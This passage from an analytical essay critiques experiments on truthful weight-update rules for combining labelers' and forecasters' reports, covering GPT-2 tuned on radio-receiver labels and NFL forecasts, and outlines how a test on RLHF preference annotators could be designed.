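In a less extreme pool, the weight would be spread much more evenly. If the best worker lost 0.18 per slot and the other four each lost 0.20, the best worker would have only 30% of the weight after 500 slots with the same step size. The regret would still be small. A chart of weight shares therefore mostly shows how far apart the workers are, and regret is the better test of the rule.

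In the version with one report per slot, worker 1's chance of being asked gets close to 0.8 within 2,500 slots. It can't exceed about 0.85, because the rule never lets a raw weight fall below β (about 0.043 in this run), so the other four workers always have some chance of being asked. Even at that limit, asking them would add about 0.06 to the regret per slot.

Hao and Duan also varied the size of the pool from 5 to 25 workers. The regret per slot fell toward zero in every case, but larger pools took longer. Hao and Duan don't give the error ranges for these pools.

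An experiment with 50 workers compared the paper's rule with expectation-maximization (EM), the median and Hedge. The paper reports that regret per slot fell in longer runs only for its rule. The result for Hedge is surprising because its learning rate equaled the rule's step size, which shrinks in longer runs. With such a learning rate and honest reports, Hedge's regret per slot also tends to zero.

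Misreporting doesn't seem to explain it, at least if workers exaggerate only as far as it helps them. Hedge averages each worker's loss over the prompts in a slot, so with 20 prompts, each one has a twentieth of the effect it would have alone. For a worker who thinks the outcomes are independent, the best exaggeration is at most the learning rate divided by 80. With 50 workers and 500 slots, this bound is about 0.001. Hao and Duan's proof that Hedge isn't truthful uses slots with a single prompt, where the incentive to misreport is much stronger.

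Hao and Duan don't say how they generated the simulated workers' misreports, so their comparison provides little evidence against Hedge. The workers may have misreported far more than was in their interest, or some other part of the set-up may have worsened Hedge's performance.

### Radio receivers and GPT-2

Hao and Duan tested their method on a real dataset from spectrum sensing, the task of detecting whether a radio channel is in use. The data come from five software-defined radios and cover about 500,000 transmissions on four neighboring channels. The "workers" are receivers, each of which uses its own measurements to estimate the probability that a channel is busy.

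The test had 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items, in the order they were recorded. In each round, an aggregation scheme combined the receivers' probabilities into labels, and Hao and Duan used DPO to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on those labels. The number of parameters they updated was about 0.24% of the model's total. They determined the model's answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the words BUSY and IDLE.

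They compared their rule with EM, Hedge, the median, a Bayesian estimate of each worker's accuracy, and Liu and Etesami's weighted vote. Their rule had the highest win-rate, the median came second, and the other methods were well behind. The top two stayed in the same order for all four sizes of GPT-2 and for pools of 5, 15 and 25 workers. This order also held with one report per round, although the median then received three.

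These results depend heavily on Hao and Duan's win-rate, which counts the test prompts that tuning corrected but not those where it introduced mistakes. In work on fine-tuning, a win-rate is usually the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Hao and Duan's version can't exceed the original model's error rate. If the original is right 70% of the time, a perfect tuned model would have a win-rate of 30%. A model that reversed all of the original's answers would have the same win-rate, although it would be right only 30% of the time.

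Hao and Duan write that training on labels from EM and Hedge made the model worse than the original GPT-2. The win-rate can't show this, because it is never negative and a low value means only that there were few corrections. Plain accuracy for the original and tuned models would have shown whether the model got worse.

The ceiling also explains why win-rates fell slightly for larger versions of GPT-2. Hao and Duan note that the larger models made fewer mistakes before tuning, which left fewer to correct.

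The weights separate little in twenty rounds. With 5 workers, Hao and Duan's formula sets the step size at about 0.27. If the best worker has a loss of 0.05 per round and the others have a loss of 0.25, the best worker has 42% of the weight in the last round. With 25 workers, that share is 16%. The labels are thus still mixtures of many workers' reports, and the run is far too short for the regret bound to be useful.

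With the same reports and the same rate, Hedge would give the best receiver 41% of the weight instead of 42%. Such similar weights seem unlikely to produce very different models. Hao and Duan attribute the difference to strategic misreporting, but receivers don't want influence, so any misreports must have been part of the simulation. A receiver programmed to maximize its raw weight under Hedge at this rate would never exaggerate by more than 0.07 or switch between BUSY and IDLE. The incentive to misreport could be larger at a much higher rate, but the paper doesn't give the rate for this test.

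The test also lacks the most relevant comparison, with the best labeler in hindsight. Hao and Duan neither report the regret nor train a model on the best receiver's probabilities alone, so the results can't show how close any scheme came to that labeler. They also leave out the uniform average, the main method they compared against in their 2024 paper. It is unclear how data from five radios provided 15 or 25 workers.

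At most, the test suggests that labels from their rule helped GPT-2 correct more of its mistakes on one detection task than labels from the other schemes did. The test doesn't involve human judgment or responses that differ in quality.

### Football forecasters

Freeman and colleagues used real people's forecasts from a public contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight. Before every National Football League game, the site published information about both teams' past performance. Contestants then gave the probability that each team would win, and a public leaderboard showed who had been most accurate.

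Each season had 267 games, which serve as the slots. In the 2018–2019 season, only 302 of the 15,702 participants made a forecast for every game. In the following season, 375 of 15,140 did. Freeman and colleagues used only these complete records, about 2% of the contestants. For each pool size, they drew ten random groups, ran every method 50 times on each group, and measured regret using squared loss.

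Their Weighted-Score Update, which is truthful for forecasters who look one slot ahead, had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative update that Hao and Duan later adopted. This held whether the method followed one forecaster at random or averaged the reports by weight.

The Weighted-Score Update did worse than Hedge, as the theory predicts for the squared loss. With 5 forecasters and 267 games, the Weighted-Score Update guarantees a regret of at most 0.155 per game, while Hedge with a suitable learning rate and averaging guarantees at most 0.012. The actual gap was smaller than these bounds suggest, because the Weighted-Score Update with averaging did considerably better than its guarantee.

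The lottery that keeps forecasters honest even when they plan ahead did worse than the Weighted-Score Update, especially in large pools. Since the known gains from planning ahead are tiny, Freeman and colleagues expect the Weighted-Score Update to be the better choice in practice even when forecasters plan ahead.

When the methods received only one report per game, the truthful version did only slightly worse than EXP3, although its guarantee is useless for a season this short.

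Every method received the same reports, so the experiment measures the disadvantage of a truthful update but not its benefit. Forecasters might have answered differently if they had known that Hedge would determine their influence. The leaderboard may also have affected their reports, because a contestant who wants to finish first can have reason to take risks. The experiment therefore measures regret relative to the forecasters' reports, which may differ from their beliefs.

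Freeman and colleagues also simulated 50 experts over 2,500 rounds to see what happens when the best experts change. The outcome was 1 with probability 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. A third of the experts drew their beliefs at random from 0 to 0.7, another third from 0.3 to 1, and the rest from 0 to 1.

Every method that averaged the reports had negative regret throughout. The experts' beliefs average about 0.5, so an equal-weight label loses about 0.25 per round. Even the better experts lose about 0.31. Random beliefs therefore favor averaging, which makes the positive regret in Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation even more puzzling.

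Under the squared loss, the experts who drew from the whole range are the worst, with an expected loss of 0.333 per round compared with 0.313 for the others, although Freeman and colleagues describe them as the best over the full run. Correcting this doesn't affect the negative regret, but it changes which experts a good method should end up following.

### What a test on preference annotators would need

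No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a combining rule with the best individual in a pool of real preference annotators, though one may exist. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) addresses the related question of how to choose and combine comparisons. With an almost unlimited budget, Borda–Copeland gave better rankings than comparing random pairs. With a limited budget, the paper recommends its own method, Swiss InfoGain, for getting more information from each human judgment. These findings concern the methods' efficiency and do not show whether their results are better than the best annotator's.

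A direct test would first need outcomes that don't come from the pool of annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions that developers can check annotations against those of other annotators or against "gold label" annotations by the system's designers. Neither would work here, because the first check would favor whoever is closest to the majority and the second would favor whoever thinks most like the designers. A better source would be a separate group of users who see both responses and choose one. The researchers would have to tell the annotators in advance whether the outcome is one user's choice or the majority's.

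The annotators would have to report probabilities, and every annotator should judge the same pairs. Developers often have reason to give annotators different pairs, since this can save money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose each comparison together with the annotator who would provide the most information about it. But an annotator who gets the hardest pairs will look worse than they are. The researchers should also keep everyone's answers, since removing people who often disagree with the rest could remove the best labeler.

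Labelers should see some pairs twice, to show whether the best labeler has better judgment or is just more consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* treats an annotator's inconsistency as a sign that their answers may not express a real preference, and finds that inconsistency varies across domains and affects the combined result.

The test wouldn't have to be large. Suppose the combined label loses 0.02 more per pair than the best labeler, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. With about 400 independent pairs, a 95% confidence interval would typically just exclude zero. But the best labeler on those pairs may have come out ahead partly by luck. Besides computing the regret as defined, the researchers could also pick the best labeler on one half of the data and measure that labeler's advantage on the other half, though doing both would require more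 pairs.

Existing datasets allow only a rough version of this experiment, because they mostly record choices or grades. Treating a choice as a report of 0 or 1 makes the squared loss strongly favor averaging, as it did in the pool of six labelers who always reported 1 and four who always reported 0. The average could have the lower loss just because the annotators had no way to express doubt.

Testing whether annotators report honestly would take a further experiment. Researchers could explain the update to all annotators, then pay one random group a flat fee and the other according to their share of the weight. If the second group's reports were more extreme but no more accurate, that would be evidence of strategic exaggeration. Repeating the experiment with Hedge and the Weighted-Score Update would show whether a truthful scheme changes how people answer.
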